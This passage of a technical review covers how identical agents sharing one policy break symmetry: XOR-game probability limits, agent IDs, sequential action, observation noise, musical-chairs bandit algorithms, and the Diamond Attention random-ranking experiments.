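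But equal probabilities do not force equal actions. If each agent draws its action at random from those probabilities, the two will sometimes differ.

### How often private randomness succeeds

Let p be the probability that the shared policy gives to action A in the two-player XOR game. The players win if one draws A and the other draws B, which can happen in two ways:

P(win) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

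The square is never negative, so the players win at most half the time, and exactly half only when p = 1/2. This limit holds for any network size and any training method.

Giving each agent a private random number as an extra input does not raise the limit. An agent that chooses A whenever its number is below 0.3 still chooses A with probability 0.3, independently of its teammate. A random signal that both agents see does not raise it either. The signal may change p, but both agents then use the same new p, and the probability that they choose different actions, 2p(1 − p), is still at most 1/2.

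Let N agents choose independently among K targets, where K ≥ N, using a shared policy that chooses target k with probability p_k. The chance that all agents choose different targets is N! times the sum, over every set of N targets, of the product of their probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that this chance is highest when all targets are equally likely.

One way to see why is to take two targets with probabilities x and y and vary them while keeping x + y fixed. Sets with neither target contribute the same as before. Sets with exactly one of them come in matching pairs, whose total depends only on x + y. Sets with both contribute in proportion to xy, which is largest when x = y. Evening out two probabilities therefore never lowers the chance of success. When all K targets are equally likely, the formula for random draws without a tie applies, with K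 in place of 2ᵏ:

best P(all different) = ∏ (1 − n/K), for n from 1 to N − 1

Agents that exchange draws can draw again after a tie, but here the draw is already the action.

Three agents choosing among three targets all pick different ones with probability at most 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22. For five agents and five targets, the limit is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5 = 24/625 ≈ 0.038, or about one success in 26 attempts. Extra targets make collisions less likely, but five agents with 50 targets still collide almost one time in five.

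Patil and colleagues observed these limits in practice. The standard shared-policy methods they trained levelled off at about 0.5 with two players and scored about 0.22 in a test with three players and three actions. They call these scores the floor set by random action, but they are also the highest scores a shared policy can reach when nothing distinguishes its agents.

### What it takes to succeed every time

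To find out what certain success requires, Yuan and colleagues let each agent have its own probabilities. For each target, they take the smaller of two agents' probabilities, and they add these up over all the targets. The total, the overlap, is 1 if the two agents choose in the same way and 0 if they have no possible target in common. For any pair of agents in the group,

P(all different) ≤ 1 − overlap²/K

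Success is therefore certain only if every pair has zero overlap. In the XOR game, this means one player must always choose A and the other B.

A shared policy can guarantee that the agents choose different actions only if they see different information before they act. For example, if two agents each draw a random number and exchange the results, the policy can assign A to the agent with the higher number and B to the other. Once they have seen the numbers, they have no chance of choosing the same action, even though each was equally likely to get either role. Private randomness alone raises the chance of success from zero to the limit, and only information that the agents see before acting can raise it to one.

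### Shared policies, separate policies and value decomposition

Fu and colleagues made the XOR game a reference problem for this field when they used it to question two common practices, parameter sharing and value decomposition. They proved the limit of 1/2 for a shared policy and showed that two separate policies can exceed it.

Suppose player 1 chooses A with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their expected reward is p + q − 2pq. Policy gradient training adjusts each policy's parameters to raise this reward. The slope of the reward with respect to p is 1 − 2q, so if player 2 chooses A less than half the time, player 1 gains by choosing A more often, which gives player 2 a reason to choose it even less. The policies move apart until one player always chooses A and the other always chooses B. They can balance at p = q = 1/2, but small random variations during training push them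 away from that point. Fu and colleagues prove that this kind of training can reach a perfect outcome, and note that the starting parameters strongly affect which one it reaches.

If the players share one policy, p and q are always equal. The slope is then 2 − 4p, and following it moves p towards 1/2 from either side, so p = q = 1/2 is a maximum. When the players have separate policies, this point is a saddle point instead.

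Value decomposition learns a score for each agent's actions and combines these scores into an estimate of the team's reward. The standard methods require that if each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, the team gets its best joint action. Fu and colleagues prove that no such scores can represent the XOR payoffs. If player 1 scores A above B, then (B, A) can't count as a best joint action, although it is just as good as (A, B). The same problem arises if player 2 prefers one action. If neither player has a preference, all four joint actions count as equally good, including the two that lose. Fu and colleagues also fitted three well-known decomposition methods to the payoff table, and none reached zero error.

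The theorem is about representing the whole table, which the players don't need to do to win. If player 1's scores favour A and player 2's favour B, the players choose (A, B) and win, even though the scores misjudge (B, A). If both players use the same scores, they pick the same action and lose.

Fu and colleagues also tested a longer version of the problem called Bridge, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places. One must step aside while the other crosses, and both lose points for every step they spend away from their goals. Agents with separate policies reached the best possible score of −0.48, as did agents with a shared policy that received agent numbers. A shared policy without numbers scored −0.64, and two decomposition methods scored −1.18 and −1.48.

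### Why one agent cannot improve on the best shared policy

At p = 1/2, neither player in the XOR game can improve the result alone, because if one player chooses A half the time, they win half the time whatever the other does. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. It covers every game in which all players receive the same payoff. If interchangeable players use one strategy, and no small change that they all make together would raise the payoff, then no player can raise it alone, even with a large change. Strategies that no player can improve on alone are called a Nash equilibrium.

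The proof is by contradiction. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all n interchangeable players could shift a small probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one player's action changes would be roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more change would be roughly proportional to ε². If ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the joint shift raises the payoff. This contradicts the assumption that no small joint change can raise it.

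The converse is false, because a shared strategy can be a Nash equilibrium without being optimal. For example, if two taxis earn a reward only when both go to the same one of two places, choosing by flipping a fair coin is a Nash equilibrium, but it is the worst strategy they could share.

The theorem means that once a shared policy has reached such an optimum, engineers cannot improve the team by training just one copy further. They have to change at least two copies, though the changes can start very small. For example, if one XOR player shifts to choosing A with probability 0.6, the other should always choose B, and together they win 60% of the time. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain games in which players are indifferent between actions, a locally best symmetric strategy is stable under small joint changes exactly when it is deterministic. In randomly generated games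 with two to five players and two to five actions, the best symmetric strategy they found was random, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

Sometimes the best shared policy gives every agent the same role. In one example, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. If each robot tries for the larger reward by choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one chooses b only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time, so the robots do better if they all choose a.

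### When agents need help telling themselves apart

Agents can share a reward without being interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which two agents receive the same reward, but only agent 1's action affects it. They class two agents as the same type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations where necessary, does not change the value of any combination of policies.

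Even agents of the same type may not need help. The two doorway robots are interchangeable, but if each has a compass, a shared policy can tell the northern robot to go first. Ties arise when the agents' observations match as well. There are four common remedies:

| Remedy | What the agents need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent numbers in the observation | A different number for each agent | The agents are no longer anonymous |
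| Separate or partly separate networks | A particular network for each agent | More parameters, and less experience for each network |
| Acting in sequence | An agreed order and a view of earlier actions | N turns for N agents |
| Random noise in the observation | Messages before acting | Slower training |

### Agent numbers

With agent numbers, a shared policy can solve the XOR game without any messages: agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that numbers allow a single policy to reproduce any set of separate ones. If agent i's own policy would be πᵢ, the shared policy is

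π((o, i), a) = πᵢ(o, a)

No two agents have the same input (o, i), so these definitions cannot conflict. Terry and colleagues prove that a suitable shared policy exists, but not that training will find it, although they describe their result as enabling convergence to optimal policies.

Giving each agent its own number as an input often improves a shared policy in practice. Fu and colleagues compared shared policies with and without these numbers on ten maps of a StarCraft benchmark, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. The policies with numbers had the higher median win rate on nine maps. On a map where five marines face six, they won 89% of battles, compared with 35% without numbers. StarCraft units usually see different surroundings, so exact ties are probably rare, and some of this gain may come from agents learning specialised roles rather than from breaking ties.

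*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) compares agents that share one network with and without identifying numbers. The agents moved around a square grid and succeeded if all of them reached a single goal. With numbers, they coordinated reliably on small, sparsely filled grids, and their success rate fell towards zero as the grids became more crowded. Without numbers, the success rate was flat across all levels of crowding, and the region of reliable coordination disappeared. Training updates also became much larger and more erratic. Yamaguchi attributes these changes to complete symmetry between the agents. However, the agents start in different cells, so their observations may differ even without numbers. The experiment shows that numbers matter for this task, but it is not a clean test of identical agents with identical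 inputs.

Yuan and colleagues ran a stricter test with two copies of one language model. The copies had to collect eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages, and they wasted a step if both chose the same target. With identical descriptions and no random sampling, they succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. When they differed only in their names, A0 and A1, they succeeded in 92.7%, and the labels "leader" and "follower" raised this to 100%.

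Random sampling without labels raised the success rate to only 11–13%. If both copies chose uniformly among the remaining targets, they would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, since they could collide six times and still finish, so the one-step limit does not explain the low score. The copies evidently kept favouring the same few targets, which made their private randomness much less useful than it could have been.

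### Separate and partly separate networks

Separate networks make the agents run different programs, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. But each network learns only from its own agent's experience, which can be a serious disadvantage in large teams. On one StarCraft map, Fu and colleagues' separate networks won 13% of battles, while a shared network won more than 90%, whether or not it received each agent's number as input. In six football scenarios, separate networks clearly beat the shared network with agent numbers in three, roughly matched it in two and did worse in one. Fu and colleagues recommend always including information specific to each agent in the policy's input, and trying separate networks only if there are few agents.

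As a compromise, agents can share most of a network and differ in the rest. Kaleidoscope, a method from 2024, learns a mask for each agent that switches off some of the shared parameters. Agents with different masks are not identical, so the masks can break ties without randomness. This answers the objection by Patil and colleagues that the masks are deterministic once training ends and so don't supply the randomness that identical agents need. But someone has to install a different mask in each agent, which requires as much outside help as giving each agent a number.

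### Acting in a fixed sequence

If agents act one after another and see the earlier actions, a shared policy can win the XOR game every time. The first agent chooses either action, and the second chooses the other. Fu and colleagues call this an auto-regressive policy and write it as π(a¹, a²) = π(a¹) π(a² | a¹).

The sequential policy can also find more solutions than separate policies can. With four players and four actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions win. Separate policies that always win must settle on one of these, because any randomness would risk a collision. The sequential policy learned to use all 24. In StarCraft, it also learned a tactic in which two marines stand still and take turns shooting, so their enemy keeps turning from one to the other and reaches neither.

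Acting in sequence causes a delay that grows with the size of the team. Patil and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that anonymous agents would have to choose an order, and this is the same symmetry-breaking problem the sequence was supposed to solve. They accept that the method works where an order already exists. In that case, though, the agents could use their places in the order as agent numbers and all act at once. Sequential action is worth the delay mainly when later agents need to respond to choices they could not have predicted.

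### Random noise in observations

Random noise keeps the agents anonymous. Each agent adds random values to its observation, and the agents then exchange messages. These messages can share the random values, but the network has to learn how to use them. Morris and colleagues prove that, with either noise or unique numbers, a communicating network can give interchangeable agents any required set of outputs, to any chosen accuracy. With noise, this holds with probability as close to one as desired.

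One study compared two remedies, noise and agent numbers, on Drone Scatter, a task in which four drones search a field for a hidden target. Each drone sees only the ground directly below it, so the drones often have identical observations and need to spread out. When the drones always took their highest-rated action, agent numbers gave the shortest searches with all six communication methods. With IC3Net, one of these methods, the average search took 13.3 steps with neither remedy, 11.4 with noise and 10.1 with numbers. Drones with neither remedy did better when they chose actions at random, because each drone remembers its own last action and can use it to behave differently later.

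The comparison does not show which remedy breaks ties better. Morris and colleagues tested the drones only with noise that made up 75% of each observation, because the observations were too small for the 25% setting. The 75% setting often did badly on other tasks. In a pursuit task, it cut the success rate of a method called CommNet from 88% to 19%, and the 25% setting cut it to 48%.

In a task where ten robots push boxes that they can't fully see, lighter noise gave the best results with four of the six communication methods and never did worse than having no remedy. Morris and colleagues suggest that fixed numbers encourage a network to learn behavior tied to particular agents, while noise that changes at every step forces it to learn rules that work regardless of which agent draws which value.

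## How agents settle into different roles over repeated rounds

Two identical agents using private randomness win the XOR game at most half the time in a single round. They can do much better if they play repeatedly and see the result of each round. Each agent flips a fair coin to choose A or B until their choices differ, then repeats its winning choice forever. The first success takes two rounds on average, and the chance that the agents have not yet succeeded after t rounds is 2⁻ᵗ, as with the robots' lamps. The robots compared coins before moving, but here the agents earn no reward in a round when their choices match. They lose only one round on average, so they win about 99 of the first 100.

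After a collision, both agents remember the same choice and the same result, so they have learned nothing that could separate them. After a success, one remembers choosing A and the other remembers choosing B, and this memory then works like an agent number.

### Using the first success as a label

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games of this kind, in which players with identical preferences use precedents to reach and keep coordination. In the simplest version, two players win if they choose matching actions, but they have no common names for the actions. When each player has two actions, this game is equivalent to the XOR game, because swapping the names of one player's actions turns matching into differing.

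In the proposed solution, the players choose at random until they succeed, then either repeat their actions or both switch in every round. Goyal and Janssen (1996) object in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that both continuations are equally good, so one player may repeat while the other switches, and they fail to coordinate again. Goyal and Janssen conclude that the players need an earlier convention about how to use a precedent. Copies of one program already have such a convention because the program specifies which continuation to use, but agents from different designers may not.

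With three actions, two players trying to match can be certain of doing so by the second round. If they fail to match in the first, each rules out its own action and the one that would have matched its partner's. That leaves each player one action, and these two actions match. This method doesn't help agents that must choose different actions, because two agents that have just collided would rule out the same actions.

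People do not always find such rules. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning only when the experimenters limited both the mental demands on the players and the information they received. Irrelevant information and more complex tasks hindered learning, and players sometimes failed to find the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

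### Musical chairs

The same idea works for n agents and K slots, where n ≤ K and each slot can serve one agent. Researchers study this as the multi-player bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player tries to find the best of several options with unknown average rewards. In the multi-player version, agents that choose the same option in the same round collide and receive nothing. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, trace most of the interest in this problem to radios that must share channels without a central controller.

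In *Multi-Player Bandits*, Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015) introduced a rule called musical chairs. In each round, every agent without a slot picks one at random. If no other agent picked the same slot, the agent keeps it forever, even if others later collide with it.

To find how quickly an agent settles, suppose that u agents are still unsettled, including the one in question. The settled agents hold n − u slots, which leaves K − n + u free. The agent settles if it picks a free slot and the other u − 1 unsettled agents all avoid that slot:

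P(agent settles) = (K − n + u)/K × (1 − 1/K)ᵘ⁻¹

At least one slot is free, so the first factor is at least 1/K. Since u is at most K, the second factor is at least (1 − 1/K)ᴷ⁻¹, which is above 1/e. Each unsettled agent therefore has at least a 1/(eK) chance of settling each round, so it waits at most eK rounds on average. Rosenski and colleagues prove a weaker bound, with e² in place of e, because they also allow for agents that arrive late and choose at random.

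The bound holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. Adding up the chances for all n agents gives

P(some agent is unsettled after t rounds) ≤ n(1 − 1/(eK))ᵗ ≤ n e^(−t/(eK))

The chance that any agent is still unsettled after eK ln(n/δ) rounds is therefore at most δ. For eight agents, eight slots and δ = 1%, that is 146 rounds. Fewer rounds are enough, because when many agents compete, many slots are also free. The first factor is at least u/K, and u(1 − 1/K)ᵘ⁻¹ is at least 1 for u between 1 and K, so the chance of settling is at least 1/K per round, and 54 rounds are enough.

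Most of the gain comes from letting an agent keep a role once it has picked one that no other agent picked. The table compares musical chairs, which does this, with a rule that makes all the agents choose again unless they all picked different roles.

| Agents and slots | Average rounds if everyone redraws | Average rounds with musical chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 26 | 7.3 |

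If there are exactly as many slots as agents (n = K), the slot numbers put the agents in a strict order, and the agent in slot 1 can lead. If there are more slots than agents, the agents still get distinct names, but slot 1 may stay empty, leaving them without a leader. An agent knows that its own slot is final, but it can't tell directly when the others have settled.

The agents don't need to know their number, n, if all slots are equally good. To settle on the n best slots, they first have to learn n and which slots those are. In Rosenski and colleagues' algorithm, they learn both by choosing at random for a while. With K slots, an agent then collides with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻¹, so it can estimate n from its collision rate. For ten slots, the rate is about 34% for five agents, 41% for six and 47% for seven. By Rosenski and colleagues' bound, an agent needs about 26,500 rounds to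 identify n with 99% confidence in this case, but their experiments used only 3,000. In those experiments, six agents on ten slots lost no further reward after the learning period.

Once settled, agents can communicate through collisions. Boursier and Perchet describe algorithms in which one agent collides with another to send a 1 and avoids it to send a 0. A later algorithm elects a leader that tests the slots and tells the others when the list of best slots changes. As the number of rounds grows, the algorithm's losses match the lowest a central controller could achieve.

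### When agents cannot tell that they collided

An agent that receives no reward may have collided, or its channel may not have been working in that round. In *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018) let agents settle only after a positive reward, which proves that they were alone. A zero therefore never leads two agents to claim the same channel, but it delays settling. If a free channel gives a positive reward with probability at least μ, the lower bound on an agent's chance of settling in each round falls to μ/(eK), so a channel that works a tenth of the time can make the wait ten times as long.

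If some slots almost never give a reward, the worst slot can make agents wait a long time. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021), the agents first find one good slot, then play musical chairs with K virtual slots that all give the same average reward as the good one. Each agent uses the good slot only about once every K time steps, but the wait no longer depends on the worst slot.

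If agents receive no information about the result, the one-round limit of 1/2 still holds on average, however long they play.

Missed collisions are more harmful than missing rewards. Suppose that two agents play musical chairs with two slots, and each fails to notice a collision 5% of the time. About one pair in 156 will then settle in the same slot and collide forever, because settled agents ignore later collisions.

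An older rule avoids this problem by making an agent choose again after every collision it notices, even if it had a slot to itself before. Two agents that wrongly settle in the same slot soon separate. But an unsettled agent can drive others out of good slots, and so can a false alarm. For three agents and three slots, the older rule takes 4.5 rounds on average even without errors, compared with 3.75 for musical chairs.

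### Agents that join and leave

Musical chairs lets a newcomer look for a free slot without disturbing the settled agents' choices. When an agent leaves, however, a good slot may stay empty while other agents remain in worse ones. Rosenski and colleagues solve this by restarting the whole procedure at regular intervals, which requires a shared clock.

Frequent restarts waste rounds on relearning roles, while rare ones leave the agents in an outdated arrangement for longer. Suppose each restart reduces the total reward by c units, and each of x arrivals and departures reduces it by up to one unit per round until the next restart. Over T rounds with a restart every L rounds, the total loss is roughly cT/L + xL. This is smallest when L = √(cT/x), which gives a loss of 2√(cxT). The loss per round therefore shrinks as T grows, provided x grows more slowly than T.

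Rosenski and colleagues compared this method with one that never restarts but tries other slots less and less often. The second method can fail badly when another agent arrives late. The first agent occupies the best slot so consistently that the newcomer never learns its value, and after the first agent leaves, the newcomer rarely tries that slot again. In a simulation with ten slots and about five agents, where arrivals and departures alternated, the restarting method did worse than the other method over 500,000 rounds but better over six million.

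### Taking turns

In the XOR game, it doesn't matter which agent gets which action. But if each agent has its own reward, a permanent arrangement can be unfair. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) considers agents that want to transmit over the same channel. An agent earns 1 if it transmits alone, 0 if it stays quiet, and −c if it collides. In the efficient stable outcomes for two agents, one transmits in every round and the other earns nothing. There is also a fair stable outcome, in which each transmits with probability 1/(1 + c), but both earn zero on average.

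Cigler and Faltings get close to both goals with a signal that every agent can see, such as the time on a shared clock. The signal takes K values at random, and each agent keeps a table with one entry for each value. An entry either names a channel or tells the agent to stay quiet. The agents fill their tables with random channels and then update the entry for the current signal:

- After transmitting alone, an agent keeps the entry.
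- After a collision, it changes the entry to "quiet" with probability p, for example 1/2.
- If the entry is "quiet", the agent listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, it writes the channel into the entry.

The agents break the tie with private randomness, not the shared signal, and do so separately for each signal value. With one channel, this resembles Prodinger's coin-flipping election, except that if the last candidates all drop out, all N agents try again. For one signal value and one channel, N agents settle with probability one, taking on average on the order of log N / (p(1 − p)) rounds.

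Two robots could use the last digit of a shared clock to decide who goes through a doorway first. Each of the ten digits is equally likely to be assigned to either robot, which then goes first whenever the clock shows that digit. The robots get five digits each about a quarter of the time, and one robot gets all ten only once in 512 cases.

To measure fairness, Cigler and Faltings use the Jain index, which is 1 when all agents have equal shares. If X is the number of signal values for which an agent can transmit, N agents that share C channels have an index of

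J = E[X]² / E[X²] = CK / (CK + N − C)

With ten agents and one channel, the fairness index is 0.1 for a single signal value, about 0.53 for ten values and 0.9 for 81. Greater fairness takes longer to learn because the agents must learn a separate allocation for each value. In simulations, the learning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of values. With two general-purpose learning algorithms, the agents also learned to use every channel without collisions, but they took longer, and the same agents kept the channels forever.

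Agents that join late can end up with larger or smaller shares than those already settled. In one simulation with a single channel, a quarter of the agents started together, and the others joined one at a time after the existing agents had settled. When newcomers tried to transmit on every signal value, the last quarter to arrive ended up with about 4.5 times the share of the first quarter. When newcomers instead claimed only as many values as an average agent held, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. In the second case, a newcomer collides on every value it claims, while each established agent collides on only a few of its own, so the newcomer gives up more often.

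Wrong feedback also does more harm than a wrong signal. With 32 agents, channel use dropped sharply when about 1% of the agents' observations were wrong, but the agents coped with wrong signal readings until the error rate reached about 10%.

All of this assumes that the agents cooperate. An agent that never gives way after a collision can take the channel for every signal value, and the others then do best by staying quiet. Cigler and Faltings note that preventing this requires some deduction from an agent's payoff for using the channel.

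### Lasting roles and roles redrawn at every step

An agent that settles into a role keeps it until something disrupts the group. The agents in Patil and colleagues' work instead exchange new random numbers at every time step, so their ranks keep changing. With four agents, the one ranked first has a 1/4 chance of being first again at the next step, and the whole order has a 1/24 chance of repeating.

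In a 400-round XOR game, two agents that keep their first successful choices lose one round on average. If they made new private draws in every round, they would lose about 200. If they exchanged draws before every round, they would lose almost none but would need 400 exchanges instead of one.

A lasting role suits a job that takes many steps, such as carrying a box across a room, because a robot that changes roles halfway may leave the box on the floor. Lasting roles also let teammates predict what the robot will do next. But if the robot breaks down, its role stays empty until the others notice. With new draws at every step, the working robots divide the roles again at the next exchange, and over time each gets an equal share of the good roles. Taking turns based on a common signal also passes the good role around, but each robot knows in advance which signal values give it that role.

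## Ranking agents by random numbers inside a neural network

Patil and colleagues use a method called Diamond Attention to reassign roles among agents. At each time step, the agents exchange random numbers, and the order of those numbers determines which teammates each agent's copy of the shared network can take into account.

Attention is a way for a neural network to combine information about several items. The network gives each item a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the items' descriptions, which are lists of numbers. A mask removes some items from the average. If sᵢⱼ is the score that agent i gives to teammate j, and mᵢⱼ is 0 for a masked teammate and 1 for any other, then

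weight of j for agent i = mᵢⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ) / (sum of mᵢₗ e^(sᵢₗ) over all teammates l)

In Diamond Attention, each agent masks the teammates that rank below it but never masks tasks, such as landmarks to reach or food to collect.

### One step with three agents

Suppose A, B and C draw 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and the largest number ranks first. The opposite convention would work equally well.

| Agent | Draw | Rank | Teammates it masks | Teammates it can attend to |
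|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | B and C | None |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | B | A |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | None | A and C |

All three run the same network with the same parameters, but the mask gives each a different set of teammates. This isn't enough to separate agents with identical observations, because attention averages the teammates' descriptions. If A and C have the same description, averaging the two gives B the same result as C gets from A alone.

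A second layer of attention solves this. In a simple example network, agents attend only to their teammates and all start with the same description, v. In the first layer, A receives nothing because it has nobody to attend to, while B and C both receive v. A's description now differs from the other two, which still match. In the second layer, C receives A's new description, and B receives a mixture of A's and C's. All three descriptions are now different, so the rest of the network can turn them into different actions.

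Two layers can separate a team of any size. If all the scores are equal, the share of the mixture from agents other than the first-ranked one is 0 for the second-ranked agent, 1/2 for the third, 2/3 for the fourth, and so on. But if agents in this network could also attend to themselves, every average would be v and the mask would not separate any agents, so the network would need the draws as an additional input.

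The network must learn during training which action to take at each rank, because the mask doesn't specify actions. For example, it can learn to choose the first action when it can attend to no teammates. But Diamond Attention builds the comparison of random numbers into the network, unlike Morris and colleagues' noisy observations.

### The theorem and its proof

Patil and colleagues prove that in the XOR game with n actions, if n identical players each share k bits, their probability of winning is at most the probability that n random k-bit strings all differ.

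The proof starts with any program that plays the game optimally and sends at most k bits per player. If a player finishes early, it adds zeros until it has sent exactly k bits. Every player follows this rule, so they all still run the same program. Each player then chooses its action using its own k-bit string and the full set of strings.

If two players send the same string, they have the same probability for every action, and the proof counts this as a collision. If all the strings differ, the program can always give each player a different action. The probability of winning is therefore at most the probability that all the strings differ. Because the players run identical programs, that probability is highest when all 2ᵏ strings are equally likely, which gives the limit in the theorem. The second half of the proof shows that players can reach this limit if each sends k random bits and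 uses its rank to choose its action.

The first half leaves out the private coins that tied players can still flip. For two players, the correct limit is 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so a private coin after a tie helps as much as one more shared bit.

The difference can be large when strings are short. With three players and two bits each, the theorem gives 37.5%. Exactly two players tie in 56% of games. If the third player then takes an agreed action and the tied players each flip a coin to choose between the other two actions, the group wins half of those games. Adding the rare wins after a three-way tie raises the total to about 67%. The theorem holds as stated if the players must act deterministically once they have shared their bits. Ordinary software uses strings long enough to make ties so rare that the correction hardly matters.

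### Whether shared random bits are necessary

Patil and colleagues also present their XOR results as confirmation of earlier theory. They credit a 2005 article by John Case and others, *On learning to coordinate*, with the finding that deterministic programs can't beat random choice in symmetric coordination tasks. In the conference version, published under the same title, Case, Jain and colleagues (2003) proved different results about computable "coordinators", programs that learn to coordinate with other players. They showed that a limited number of random bits lets a coordinator succeed in cases where deterministic ones can't, and that a team of deterministic coordinators can't fully replace a randomised one.

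The framework comes from Franco Montagna and Daniel Osherson. Two players repeatedly choose 0 or 1, and they have learned to coordinate if their choices match from some point on. A coordinator has to work out how each of a range of possible partners behaves. Two copies of one deterministic program would match from the first round, so symmetry helps the players here, whereas it makes them fail in the XOR game. Case and colleagues' theorem shows that random bits can be useful in learning, but not that identical agents need them or that agents need to share them.

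A later result is closer to that claim. Leshno and Sudan (2013), in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, study two players who must agree on what their messages mean. Without some initial asymmetry, deterministic players can't guarantee that they will coordinate in every round after a finite learning period. Random choices can supply that asymmetry under certain conditions.

The phrase "shared random bits" is also ambiguous, since it can mean one public signal instead of separate draws that agents exchange. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) uses a public signal to reproduce both winning outcomes of the XOR game with equal probability. For example, both players might see the same coin flip, with player 1 choosing A on heads and player 2 choosing A on tails. They never collide, even without sending messages, because each player has a different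 rule for reading the coin. The coin only selects one of the two winning outcomes, so it wouldn't help copies of one policy with identical observations.

Exchanged draws are therefore necessary only in a narrower case, when copies of one policy have identical observations, no labels and a single round.

### The XOR experiments

Patil and colleagues trained their network on the XOR game for 50,000 time steps and compared it with seven other methods. Six were shared-policy methods with no fixed order of play, and the seventh, the Multi-Agent Transformer, has agents choose in a fixed sequence. The table gives two success rates for each test, the first with agents that always took their most probable action and the second with agents that chose actions at random according to their probabilities.

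| Training game | Test game | Six shared-policy methods | Multi-Agent Transformer | Diamond Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions | The same | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 players, 3 actions | The same | 0 / 0.22 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 players, 3 actions | 3 players, 3 actions | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.44 | 0 / 0 |

In the first two rows, the six shared-policy methods score exactly what the theory predicts for indistinguishable agents. Players with ranks win every time, as do players that act in sequence, so random ranks are not the only way to break the tie.

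Diamond Attention lost its advantage when a policy trained with two players was tested with three. It won no games, even when its agents drew their actions at random. The six simpler methods won 22% of theirs, but only because their agents were still guessing. In training, the two players needed only two of the three actions, so the network could learn "attend to nobody, choose A" and "attend to one teammate, choose B" without learning when to choose C. In the test, the third-ranked player could attend to two teammates, which had never happened during training, and it evidently chose an action that was already taken.

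The exchange worked, since it gives three agents distinct ranks as easily as two, but the learned link between ranks and actions didn't carry over. A programmer could have written the rule "take the action whose number equals your rank", which works for any number of agents.

### Larger teams in two movement tasks

The next experiments used a simulator in which agents move around a flat area. Patil and colleagues trained each method with four agents, then tested the methods that could handle other team sizes on teams of two to eight, without further training. Training lasted 1.2 million time steps, and each test covered 400 steps from 64 random starts. They divided the total reward by the number of agents to compare teams of different sizes.

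In Simple Spread, N agents have to occupy N landmarks. Every method's reward falls as the team grows because penalties add up. Patil and colleagues judged that Diamond Attention stayed close to the best achievable reward at every team size, and its results varied little between runs. Two other methods that accept teams of any size, one based on graphs and one on physical models, did poorly even with small teams and worse with larger ones.

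In Food Collection, agents gather food that reappears at random places. They earn 20 points for each item and lose points for collisions and for their distance from the food. Diamond Attention again did better than the graph-based and physics-based methods at all team sizes. Two standard shared-policy methods did about as well as Diamond Attention with four agents, but their networks accept only the team size they trained with.

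Much of this flexibility comes from attention rather than random ranks, because a weighted average can include one teammate or seven without any change to the network's parameters. In Food Collection, a version of Patil and colleagues' network without the mask did about as well as the full one. They had expected this because agents near different pieces of food already have different observations and rarely need a random tie-break.

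### Transfer to a larger StarCraft battle

The third set of experiments used SMACLite, a simplified version of the StarCraft benchmark. Patil and colleagues trained the agents on a map with five units per side, then tested them on one with eight. Each possible target is a separate action, so more enemies mean more actions, and the standard methods couldn't run on the larger map. Diamond Attention needed a different output layer to handle the extra actions.

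| Version | Win rate on the training map | Win rate on the larger map |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Attention | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| Without the mask | 100% | 0% |
| Dropout in place of the mask | 100% | 0% |

To check whether any kind of randomness would help, Patil and colleagues used dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. They conclude that the structure of the random ranking, rather than noise in general, allows coordination to survive a change of conditions.

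The mask clearly made a large difference in this test, but it lowered the score on the training map by nearly 17 percentage points. Patil and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop: the network was learning a more general solution, and the new output layer reduced what it could represent. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the 100% scores of the other two versions, which presumably needed the same output layer to run on the larger map.

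It is less certain that the mask helped by breaking ties. StarCraft units rarely have identical observations, and the version without the mask won every battle on the training map. The mask may have helped because it trained the network on different numbers of teammates. In a five-unit team, the first-ranked agent attends to nobody and the last-ranked agent attends to four others, and each agent holds every rank at some point as the ranks change. At the start of an eight-unit battle, the top five agents still attend to between zero and four teammates, as in training, whereas without the mask all eight agents attend to seven teammates instead of the four in training.

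If this explanation is right, agents might do just as well if each ignored a random number of teammates, without any common ranking. Dropout doesn't test this, because it removes scattered parts of the network and not whole teammates. Engineers also normally switch dropout off after training, and if it was off here, the test compared random ranks with no randomness. The XOR results suggest that it was off, because the dropout version won no games when its agents took their most probable action, and independent noise in each agent would probably have made those actions differ sometimes.

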